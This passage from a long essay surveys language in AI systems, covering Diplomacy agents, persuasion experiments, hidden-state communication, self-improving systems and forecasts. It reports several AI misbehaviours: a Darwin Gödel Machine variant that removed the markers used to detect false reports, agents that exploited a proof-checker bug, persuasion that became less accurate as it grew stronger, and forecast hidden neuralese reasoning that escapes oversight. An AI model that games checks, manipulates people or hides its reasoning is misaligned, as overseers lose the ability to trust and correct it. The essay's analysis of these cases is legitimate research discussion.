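This doesn't show how much the talking helped. To test that, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had copies of Cicero play each other 180 times, with only three of the seven copies able to send messages. Those three gained at most 0.2 more supply centres on average when they sent sensible messages than when they sent random ones from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres.

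The researchers also ran 24 games between Cicero and people, and Cicero won 20. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the moves they were planning. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player then made a suggested move they hadn't planned. Cicero succeeded with people in 10.9 per cent of its attempts, while people succeeded with each other in 21.1 per cent. People also suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of other people's, even though Cicero broke its promises less often. The human players knew a program was playing, which may have made them suspicious.

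Cicero evidently owed most of its success to its moves. But games between copies of Cicero may understate the value of talking, because copies can predict each other well without it. A fairer test would put a silent Cicero among people who expect to negotiate and might attack a neighbour who never replies. Diplodocus didn't face this problem, since nobody in its games could talk.

Language models have since replaced these specialised systems. *DipLLM* (2025) presents a language model trained further for the no-press game, which averaged 23 per cent against opponents that included Cicero, with look-ahead search switched off for all of them. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) got ordinary language models to play the full game without special training. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2, a Chinese model, by 3.1 points when neither could send messages, but by only 0.65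 when they could. A point is roughly one supply centre or one extra year of survival. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. This is weak evidence, with only 20 games per model in each version, but it suggests that talking can create obligations as well as opportunities.

### Persuasion outside games

Newer models are also much better at persuading people. In "The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI" (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on average, compared with people who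 had no such conversation. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and additional training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

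Survey respondents lose nothing by changing an answer, so these results may not show what people would do when something is at stake. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came a little closer to testing this with a quiz in which 1,242 participants could earn money for correct answers. A persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who would be paid for succeeding, tried to steer them by chat towards a right or wrong answer. Participants chose the answer Claude promoted 68 per cent of the time, and the answer a person promoted 60 per cent of the time. When the promoted answer was wrong, the figures were 46 and 35 per cent.

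The stakes in these experiments were small, and persuading someone to hand over a data centre is presumably harder than persuading them to change a quiz answer. But the results suggest that an agent that has read a great deal can influence strangers with little effort, without knowing much about them.

### LaCroix's argument

People may also need language to get what they want from an agent. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people value. He doesn't claim that it is sufficient. His claim is about alignment, not capability, so a machine without language could still be very good at pursuing goals that people don't share.

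The argument in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) starts from what economists call principal-agent problems. These can arise whenever one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, as when a car owner hires a mechanic.

LaCroix's first premise is that such problems come mainly from unequal information, not from conflicting aims themselves. If the owner knew everything the mechanic knows and does, the owner could offer a contract under which honest work pays best, even if the mechanic would prefer to overcharge. Even two parties with the same aim can fail if they can't communicate, as Ann and Ben did half the time at the two doors.

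The point about shared aims is convincing, but the contract works only if somebody can enforce it. A mechanic can lose customers or be taken to court. A machine that nobody could punish or switch off might ignore the contract, however much people knew about it. LaCroix acknowledges that his claim about contracts comes from an idealised economic model.

The second premise is that aligning an AI system is a problem of this kind, with a person as the principal and the machine as the agent. This seems reasonable, although designers can also change a machine's goals, which employers can't easily do with their staff.

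Next, LaCroix says that solving a problem of unequal information requires a way to transfer information, and that more complex information requires a richer channel. His last premise is that language is uniquely rich, because people can combine words to be as specific as they like. "Don't wake the baby unless the smoke alarm goes off" would be hard to convey by pointing. He concludes that sufficiently complex cases of alignment require language.

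But the machine doesn't know everything people want, and people don't know everything the machine knows or does. Language works well for telling the machine what people want, but it is much less reliable for finding out what the machine is doing, because a machine with different aims has a reason to lie. Tests, records of the machine's actions and measurements of its hidden states can inform people without relying on what it tells them, much like the photograph of the worn brake pad.

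### Watching instead of asking

A machine might also learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. LaCroix objects that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and that the method usually assumes people pursue their goals in the best way, which they often don't. He also argues that watching is slow and may take too long when the stakes are high.

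Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the first two objections more precise in 2018. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't settle such questions from behaviour alone, even by preferring the simplest explanation. The observer also needs some assumptions about how people make decisions.

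Speaking is behaviour too, so it doesn't avoid this problem completely, and a listener still has to assume something about the speaker's honesty and self-knowledge. But words can describe situations that haven't happened. A hospital can't tell from how patients have lived whether they would want a machine to keep them alive after a severe stroke, but it can ask them in advance.

Sometimes, though, people can show what they want more easily than they can say it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough. Each choice was a message to the program, but the program didn't need to understand language. Much of what people value may also be easier to recognise than to describe.

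LaCroix also offers a weaker conclusion, that language is highly valuable for aligning values. The evidence fits this better than the claim that language is necessary. He is pessimistic about today's language models because he thinks their output is literally meaningless. But he says his argument requires only a functional understanding of language, and the Gemini agents that held back their queries at another agent's request seem to have had at least that.

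## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep language?

An agent that can rewrite itself would still have reasons to speak to people in their own languages, but it could think in some other code and use that code with its copies and successors. A person who finds English clumsy, by contrast, can learn another human language but can't change the way human brains handle language.

### The case against human language

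Liu (2026) lists the main complaints about text in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of ways for AI agents to exchange hidden states. Text is slow because the sender has to produce a message one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it all again. Polite phrases and hedging make messages longer, and a phrase such as "the previous step" leaves the reader to work out which step the writer means. Text also leaves out the alternatives the model considered for each token and how likely each one was. Liu acknowledges that a longer message could include these, but it would be even slower.

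Human languages also suit human abilities. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested in lectures from 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, that writing symbols in a single line is "chiefly a literary habit". He suspected that a very efficient language would drop it. A wiring diagram, for example, can show how a hundred parts connect, which would take pages to explain in words.

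Wanting to hide its plans would be a weak reason for an agent to give up human language. Outsiders can read English, but the agent could encrypt it. Hidden states aren't reliably secret, since researchers are learning to turn them into text.

### Agents that exchange hidden states

In latent communication, agents send each other hidden states instead of text. The usual argument for this, as for latent reasoning, is that a hidden state can hold far more information than a token. Many of the eighteen works that Liu compares send a KV cache, the stored numbers a transformer uses to access earlier text. A receiver with the same weights can add this cache to its own and continue as if it had read the text.

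Sending a cache saves time only if

*T* > *s* + *S*/*B* + *c*

where *T* is the processing time it saves, *s* is the time needed to set up the transfer, *S* is the size of the cache, *B* is the speed of the connection and *c* is the time needed to convert the cache and load it. In a model with 8 billion weights, the cache for a thousand tokens takes up roughly 150 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. Suppose that sending it saves half a second of processing. Between two chips connected at 10 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes 0.015 seconds and is well worthwhile. Over a network that carries 100 megabytes a second it takes 1.5 seconds, so text is quicker. Liu concludes that the evidence doesn't show latent communication to be better than text in general.

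Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, compared text, hidden states and a mixture of the two. Three copies of a small Llama model, with 1 billion weights, debated multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions over two rounds. In the mixed version, each message contained six hidden states in place of the reasoning, followed by a short answer in text. The researchers trained all three versions on the same data:

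| What the agents sent | Correct answers | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Hidden states, with text only for the final answer | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |
| Hidden states and short text answers | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |

The mixture used about a seventh as many tokens as text and was 0.6 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 questions from each of eight sets. The version that relied on hidden states did worst on common-sense questions, answering 56 per cent correctly compared with 64 per cent for text, but it beat text on questions about social situations, by 81 per cent to 77.

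The agents had to learn to read each other's hidden states. When Mou and colleagues left out that part of the training, accuracy fell to 44 per cent and 22 per cent of the replies had the wrong format. They tested only models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

### Does the receiver use the content?

A hidden message may help an agent even if the agent doesn't use its content. Astra, for instance, did better at competition mathematics when researchers added meaningless numbers after the question. A good way to test whether the content matters is to replace the message with one about a different question. If it does matter, the receiver should do worse.

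Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, did this with Dream-7B, which has 7 billion weights. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and repeatedly revises the whole of it, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers used 1,000 science questions that each depended on two facts, and gave each of two agents only one of the facts. One agent then had to choose among eight answers:

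| Messages received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Four, about the right question | 80.8% |
| Four, about a different question | 46.8% |
| One, about the right question, just before answering | 87.8% |

The receiver did much worse with messages about a different question than with no messages, so it was using their content. In another task, one agent knew which of ten codes to look up and the other had the list. They always succeeded when messages went both ways, and when the researchers changed a code in the list, the answer changed to match every time. A single late message was almost useless, because the agent with the list had to know which code to look up before it could reply.

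Each message was four lists of 128 numbers, about a kilobyte in total. That is enough for roughly 170 words of English, so text could easily have carried the missing fact, but Gazzaev and colleagues didn't compare their method with text. They also trained the message system separately for each task, and found no detectable benefit when they reused it on a different kind of task.

The content of a message matters much less when the receiver already has what it needs. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave a sender invented facts that the receiver couldn't have known. A model with 8 billion weights answered every question correctly with the right cache, and about a quarter with an irrelevant one. On school mathematics problems that the model could solve alone, it got 93.7 per cent right whether the cache came from the same problem or a different one. On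 medical exam questions, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but swapping it for another lowered accuracy by only 0.4, so nearly all the benefit came from having any normal cache.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that the content of messages had a larger effect in some cases. On competition mathematics, messages raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights by 15 points, and 6.7 of those points depended on the message being about the right problem. Their samples were smaller than those of Cheng and colleagues, and some effects reversed in a model twice the size.

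### Readers that keep changing

Hidden states pose an additional problem for a self-modifying agent, because each change to its weights may change what its hidden states mean. Twelve of the eighteen works in Liu's survey assume that the sender and receiver are the same model. When Cheng and colleagues tested a published system that converts one model's cache for use by another, the receiver answered 23 per cent of the questions correctly whether it was given the right cache or the wrong one. Mou and colleagues got a Llama model and a Qwen model to exchange hidden states, but had to train a small converter for each model.

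If versions of an agent exchange hidden states directly, the number of converters they need grows quickly. Ten versions need 90, because each needs a converter for each of the other nine. With a common code, ten versions need only 20, because each needs one converter for writing and one for reading. The code could be English, a programming language or a standard set of hidden states, as long as it stays the same while the agents change. A fixed code also keeps old records readable.

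Symbols also make errors easier to correct. If each of three copies of a binary digit has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong only about three times in a million. Computers can protect a stored hidden state the same way, because they store its numbers as digits. Text helps more when agents have to interpret a message and pass it on, because each can repeat the same words. When Mou and colleagues added moderate random noise to the hidden states, accuracy held up, and they think this was because the answers themselves were in text.

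### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

An agent may also need symbols to build its successors. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build others as complicated as itself, or more so, when a machine tool is normally more complicated than the things it makes. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he imagined a machine floating among spare parts, with a description written in code. The machine has three units:

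- A builder reads the description and assembles whatever it describes.
- A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
- A controller starts the builder and then the copier, puts the new description into the new machine, and releases it.

If the description covers all three units, the new machine can do everything the original could, including reproduce.

The copier is essential because if the builder also had to make the new description, the old one would need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that the machine avoids this by using the same description both as instructions and as something to copy.

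The description can also include extra equipment unrelated to reproduction. If a copying error changes that part, the offspring has different equipment but can still reproduce, so useful changes can accumulate over generations. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler ones, and guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts. Biologists later found that cells also use DNA in both ways, by copying it and by making proteins from it.

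A machine might instead inspect itself and copy what it found. Von Neumann argued that it would have to turn what it found into a description anyway, so it was simpler to start with one. His design shows that a description is enough, but doesn't prove that one is necessary. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that he wanted to know what machines need in order to evolve, rather than the simplest way to make a copy.

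A software agent already meets his requirement. A computer can run or copy both the agent's code and the file that contains its weights. This gives the agent a reason to keep some digital code, but no reason to keep anything like English.

### A machine that has to prove its improvements

Von Neumann's machine changes only through accidents. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one that would improve itself deliberately, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that starts with some method of solving problems and a set of axioms about its hardware, its code and its goal. It searches for a proof that a particular change to its code would be useful. When it finds one, it makes the change, which can affect any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

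For example, suppose the program sorts a list of 1,000 names by comparing every pair, which takes about 500,000 comparisons, and then finds a method that takes about 10,000. Before switching, it has to prove that the new method serves its goal better, even counting the time needed to switch, and that it wouldn't gain more by continuing to look for an even better method.

A Gödel machine may never send a message to anyone, but it can't work without a formal language, because it must prove that a new method is better before switching to it. A proof is a series of statements, each following from earlier ones by exact rules. A hidden state might encode a strong expectation that the new method will work, but the machine can't check that expectation line by line as it can a proof.

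The demand for proof is also the main weakness of the idea. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber writes that if the machine has no provably useful way to rewrite itself, humans won't find one either. This may be true of provable improvements, but people often adopt useful changes that they can't prove will help.

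A machine that acts only on proofs faces a deeper difficulty when it wants to build a successor that does the same. The successor will face choices that the machine can't foresee, so the machine needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. In a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that the machine can't get this guarantee in the obvious way if the successor uses the same rules of proof.

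The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if this system proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", it can also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The same holds for any other statement. A system that could prove its own reliability about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, so its proofs would not show that anything is true.

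A machine can safely vouch for a successor with weaker rules, but that successor can vouch only for one with still weaker rules. If the original machine has 100 extra assumptions, each stating that the rules below it can be trusted, it can start a line of 100 successors before the assumptions run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested some ways round this, all with drawbacks. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and can trust its own future judgements in that weaker sense, but needs an impractical amount of computing. An agent could also just build a successor and test it.

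### What self-modifying systems edit today

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, relies on tests instead of proofs. It started with one programming agent, a language model with Python code that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its collection. A model examined a record of one of that agent's failures and suggested an improvement, which the agent then made to its own code. If the new version still worked, the system tested it and added it to the collection.

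After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, compared with 20 per cent at the start. It had learned to view part of a file at a time, make more precise edits, and try several solutions before choosing one. In another experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false reports. The researchers could see how it had cheated because the change was in ordinary code.

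*Hyperagents* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a successor that can also edit the procedure that proposes changes, which the earlier system could not alter because people had set it. The successor added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, and these additions also helped with other types of task.

Both systems edit Python code and English instructions but don't change the language model's weights. The model already reads English and Python, so there was little reason to replace either. A system that could also change its weights might find something better, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

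### Could it explain itself to us?

If an agent replaced human language with something better suited to its own concepts, people might want a translation. In one online discussion, a participant doubted that a superintelligence could provide one. They argued that an amoeba can't understand a fish, a fish can't understand a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee can't understand human ethics however patiently people explain it, and they saw no reason to think this series ends with humans.

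Others replied that chimpanzees lack language, while people and the machine would both have it. One pointed out that the same series also supports the opposite conclusion. A fish can't explain anything to an amoeba, but people can teach a dog some of what they like and dislike, so the ability to explain seems to improve with intelligence, and a superintelligence might be very good at it.

Another participant proposed a test in which the machine explains its goals, then describes several possible futures, and a person tries to rank them as the machine would. If the person does better than before the explanation, they have understood something. This standard is sensible because it allows for partial understanding. The sceptic doubted that the machine could describe such futures in human language.

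One participant tried to prove that translation must always be possible. The machine learns its first language from people, so everything it can say at that stage has an English translation. If it could use that language to learn a new idea, a person could learn the idea the same way, given unlimited time. An objector replied that many new words come from noticing a pattern in the world rather than from definitions in older words. A child learns "red" this way, and a machine might learn a pattern that no human could recognise. The sceptic added that, by the same reasoning, everything humans say would seem to be translatable into the calls of their ancestors.

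Human memory may limit what people can understand, even if every word has a translation. Suppose an idea takes 100,000 pages to explain, and no page makes sense without most of the others in mind. A person could write it all down but might never grasp it. One reply is that people often understand things they can't hold in their heads all at once, such as a long novel. Readers can do this with a novel because they can follow one chapter at a time and remember a summary of the rest. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's most useful ideas would also divide this way.

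The agent's goals may be much easier to explain than its plans. "Make as many paper clips as possible" states a complete goal in seven words, though a plan for achieving it could be far beyond anyone's understanding.

There is a little evidence on this from chess. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's hidden states and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions, then did better on new positions that used the same concepts. AlphaZero was not trained on language, and the players learned the concepts from examples, without definitions. But these were four of the world's best players, and the researchers had selected only concepts that could be taught.

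## What did forecasters expect advanced AI to be like, and what has happened?

Many ideas about self-improving machines date from a time when no program could hold a sensible conversation. People who wrote about advanced AI then often wanted to stop readers from imagining a human mind inside a computer.

### Optimisers without human minds

In posts from 2008, Yudkowsky called an advanced AI a "really powerful optimization process". According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Really powerful optimization process*, he used this term because "artificial intelligence" can suggest something human, whereas a machine without human qualities or feelings could still change the future drastically and precisely.

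In one post, Yudkowsky contrasted bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, with a person who can look at both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. He considered this ability to work across many fields essential to intelligence. In another post, he replied to a proposal for a safe AI that would only answer questions, saying that the machine would still have to choose what to compute to find good answers, so it would be an optimiser too.

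Nick Hay's "The Stamp Collecting Device" (2007) is a thought experiment about an optimising machine. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* quotes his description of a device that spends a year connected to the internet, sending and receiving packets of data. For every possible sequence of packets, the device uses a model of the universe to predict how many stamps its owner would end up with. It then sends the sequence that would yield the most.

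No computer could do this, because a single packet of 1,500 bytes can take 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ different forms, a number with 3,613 digits. The device closely resembles AIXI, except that it maximises stamps instead of reward.

Packets can carry a bid in an online auction, a computer virus or an email. If the model predicts that a polite letter will persuade a collector to post his albums, the device will send it. The device would then be communicating, although no part of its design deals with words. To predict this, the model must already cover how people respond to English. Hay doesn't explain where this knowledge would come from, joking that "this margin is too small for the details".

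In "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom warns against assuming that machines have human motives. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like people than such an alien, and might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His "orthogonality thesis" states that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The thesis is about goals, so an AI that wanted only to count sand might still be fluent in English.

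None of these writers predicted that advanced AI would lack language. Yudkowsky expected it to talk well. In 2002 he played an imprisoned AI in two text conversations, and both times he persuaded the other person to let it out. In a 2008 book chapter he imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories, then gets someone to mix the products by paying or tricking them.

They also didn't predict that engineers would build such systems by training them on human writing. Hutter came closer in 2006, when he offered a prize for compressing 100 million characters of Wikipedia. A program needs fewer bits to store a word it can predict, so compressing text well depends on predicting words, which is the skill that language models learn.

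### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) considered the idea of an agent that always chooses the best means to its goal to be anthropomorphic also, because it began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, including the service of developing new ones.

Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A superhuman translator would benefit from training on a vast range of text and from deep knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, history and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text. If developers reward only quality and efficiency, any computation spent on other plans is waste, and training will tend to remove it. He concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour.

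Drexler was right about much of the role language would play. He expected developers to guide AI systems in ordinary language, and suggested that systems could learn what people approve of from news, novels and advice columns. He also expected developers to separate learning from use, and the weights of today's models mostly do stay fixed while people use them.

Drexler predicted less accurately how general a single system would become. He thought the best way to get broad abilities was to combine many specialised systems, and he saw no compelling value in general-purpose agents. By 2026, one model could translate, write programs and prove theorems, and companies were selling such models as agents. Drexler did allow for agents with limited tasks, so a model that books a flight and then stops still fits his description fairly well.

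### What engineers built

The most capable systems of 2026 learned first from human text, take instructions in text and mostly coordinate in it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought information about their scores, much as one would expect of an optimiser, but they organised themselves in English.

Another experiment from 2026 fits the optimiser picture less well. As Genewein and colleagues recount, Davide Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents. But some agents pointed out the cheating to the rest, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

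An agent that cared only about its score would have no obvious reason to protest cheating. People who discover cheating sometimes protest, and the models were trained on text about many such people. Bostrom considered that a machine might inherit human motives, but his example was a detailed copy of a human brain, and a model trained on human writing is a much looser copy. Its protests could come from something like a motive, or it could be imitating the people in that text.

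### Why text?

One explanation for the success of language models is that language is central to general ability. In a thought experiment similar to Silver and Sutton's, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism.

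This example supports the view that today's models depend on discoveries they inherit through language. But the model in the example has plenty of language. It lacks later discoveries, many of which people made by observing and measuring the world.

One of the report's co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, suspects that models trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. AI systems have since made major discoveries in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. These results show that models can go well beyond what people knew. They don't settle whether Lerchner is right, because mathematicians had already put the problem into symbols.

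The other explanation is convenience. An enormous amount of text was already on the internet, and customers wanted systems they could instruct in words. Text also suits the way transformers learn. During training, they can predict every word of a sentence at once, because the sentence already supplies the words before each one.

Plentiful data can't be the whole explanation, though. Video takes up far more bytes than text, yet no system trained mainly on video has become as generally capable as the leading language models. Video needs more computing to process, but text also contains far more of what people have worked out, such as why bridges fall down. Text is therefore more than a convenient format, though it may not be the only possible source of general ability.

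Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use more computing than the first stage. If models continue to improve as the share of human text shrinks, the convenience explanation will become more plausible, although these models still start from text. A system from Ineffable Intelligence or Oak Lab that became generally capable without any human text would be much stronger evidence for it. If systems trained without human text stayed narrow despite similar amounts of computing, that would suggest language is more central.

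### A date for hidden reasoning

The best-known forecast of a move away from text appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of how AI might develop. In March 2027, an invented company called OpenBrain gives its models "neuralese recurrence and memory". The models can then reason at length by passing hidden states from one token to the next. Their long-term memory consists of lists of numbers, some of which many agents share.

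According to the forecasters, companies hadn't done this by April 2025 because it makes training less efficient. If each token depends on a hidden state produced at the previous one, the network can no longer predict a whole sentence at once during training. A text of 1,000 tokens then takes 1,000 steps in sequence. The forecasters expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and the later stages would make up more of training. In those stages a model often has to write its own answers one token at a time anyway, so the loss of efficiency should be smaller.

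The shift towards later training has largely happened. The reported loop in GPT-6 Astra is a step in the predicted direction, but it allows only limited extra computation for each token. In *AI 2027*, hidden reasoning can continue as long as the task requires.

Sudoku would be a good test, since Astra can't solve most of the puzzles without written working. If a leading model in spring 2027 can solve long, hard puzzles about as well without writing as with it, the forecast will look right. If at the end of 2027 the best models still do much worse without writing, the forecast's date was wrong.

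A missed date wouldn't refute the general idea. The forecasters treated 2027 as the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also said that similar effects could come from models thinking in artificial languages that people can't easily read, or learning to hide messages to each other in harmless-looking English. They accepted that models might instead keep reasoning in mostly honest English, which would make dangerous aims much easier to notice.

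Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks communication between AIs is pivotal to the scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he describes how the models in the bad ending send hidden states directly to each other. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which publishes Google DeepMind's work on advanced AI, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should try to keep AI reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception. If companies follow this advice, the forecast could be wrong even if hidden reasoning works better.

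### Four routes to superintelligence

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The longer report that Genewein wrote with colleagues requires a superintelligent system to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less.

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
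|---|---|---|
| More computing, larger models and more data | Models keep improving steadily after good human text runs out | Progress levels off while computing keeps growing |
| A new way of building AI | A system that learns by reinforcement from the start overtakes those that begin with text | Extensions of today's method stay ahead for many years |
| Better coordination among agents | Teams beat a single agent with the same total computing, and larger teams do better still | Extra agents add little or get in each other's way |
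| AI that improves AI | Each generation shortens the time needed to develop the next | AI does most of the research, but progress doesn't speed up |

Genewein and colleagues say that developers may make progress on several routes at once. This makes the overall forecast hard to refute, because three routes would remain if one failed.

The coordination route depends most on communication. Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if individual systems stop improving at about human level, large groups could become superintelligent. They estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient programs together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year. At that rate, a company that can run 10,000 copies of a model could run 100 million four years later.

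Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people communicate slowly. A chief executive who spent five minutes with each of 10,000 employees would need about 21 working weeks. An AI chief executive could hold all these conversations at once by running copies of itself. If each copy wrote a 200-word summary, the summaries would total 2 million words, about as many as 20 long novels. Today's models can take in several books in seconds, so ordinary text would be fast enough for these summaries.

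Identical copies of a model can also share what they learn without language. Each can calculate how its weights should change in response to its own experience, and all of them can then apply the average change. People have to put what they have learned into words, and others have to reconstruct it from those words.

The slowness of human communication may have benefits. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, who argues that people form deep models and general ideas because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines that can send each other almost everything may not need such ideas or ever learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to pick up human abstractions from human data to some degree, but say they don't know whether that is enough.

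Coordination plays an even larger role in other essays from the same institute. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that human-level AI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more than any single model. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that economic transformation depends on both agents' individual skills and how well they coordinate.

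The evidence so far is mixed. Five copies of Gemini 4 Argon did far better with a message board than without one, while pairs of older models sharing a programming job did worse than one agent working alone. Genewein and colleagues also note that today's teams gain mostly from working in parallel, and much less from specialising. A team that only works faster could still achieve a great deal. But to show that coordination itself adds intelligence, a team would need to solve problems that one agent couldn't solve with the same total computing.

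## What can an observer conclude from a machine that talks, or one that does not?

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and gave two ways to tell them from real people. First, they could never arrange words to answer whatever somebody said. He accepted that a machine might cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in a certain place, but thought that even the dullest person could do far more. Second, the machines might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, because each action would need its own arrangement of parts, whereas people can apply reason to any situation.

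Descartes was right to ask whether a creature had any means of speaking before he drew a conclusion from its silence. He noted that people born deaf lack what others use for speech but invent signs instead, as the homesigners in Nicaragua did. Parrots and magpies can pronounce words, but he thought they never show that they understand them. However, his conclusion that animals have no reason at all is hard to accept after the experiments with crows and jays.

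### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a conversation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator makes as many mistakes as before. Typing hides the players' voices and appearance, and the questions can be about almost anything, from sonnets to chess.

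Turing considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and so lose the imitation game. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. On his view, playing well counts in a machine's favour, but losing is little evidence that it cannot think. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

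Language models have now done much better than that. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Guessing would make each program the choice half the time:

| Program | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
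| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and didn't know much about the world. These instructions doubled its success rate, though they can't have doubled its intelligence. Most interrogators made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Those who judged a player to be human because it didn't know something were right more often than most. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a machine is, which is not the same as how intelligent it is.

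Not everyone accepts that a machine has passed. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Jones and Bergen point out that this study used an older model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a later test in Finnish that supports Jones and Bergen. The researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but in 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

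### How fluent speech misleads

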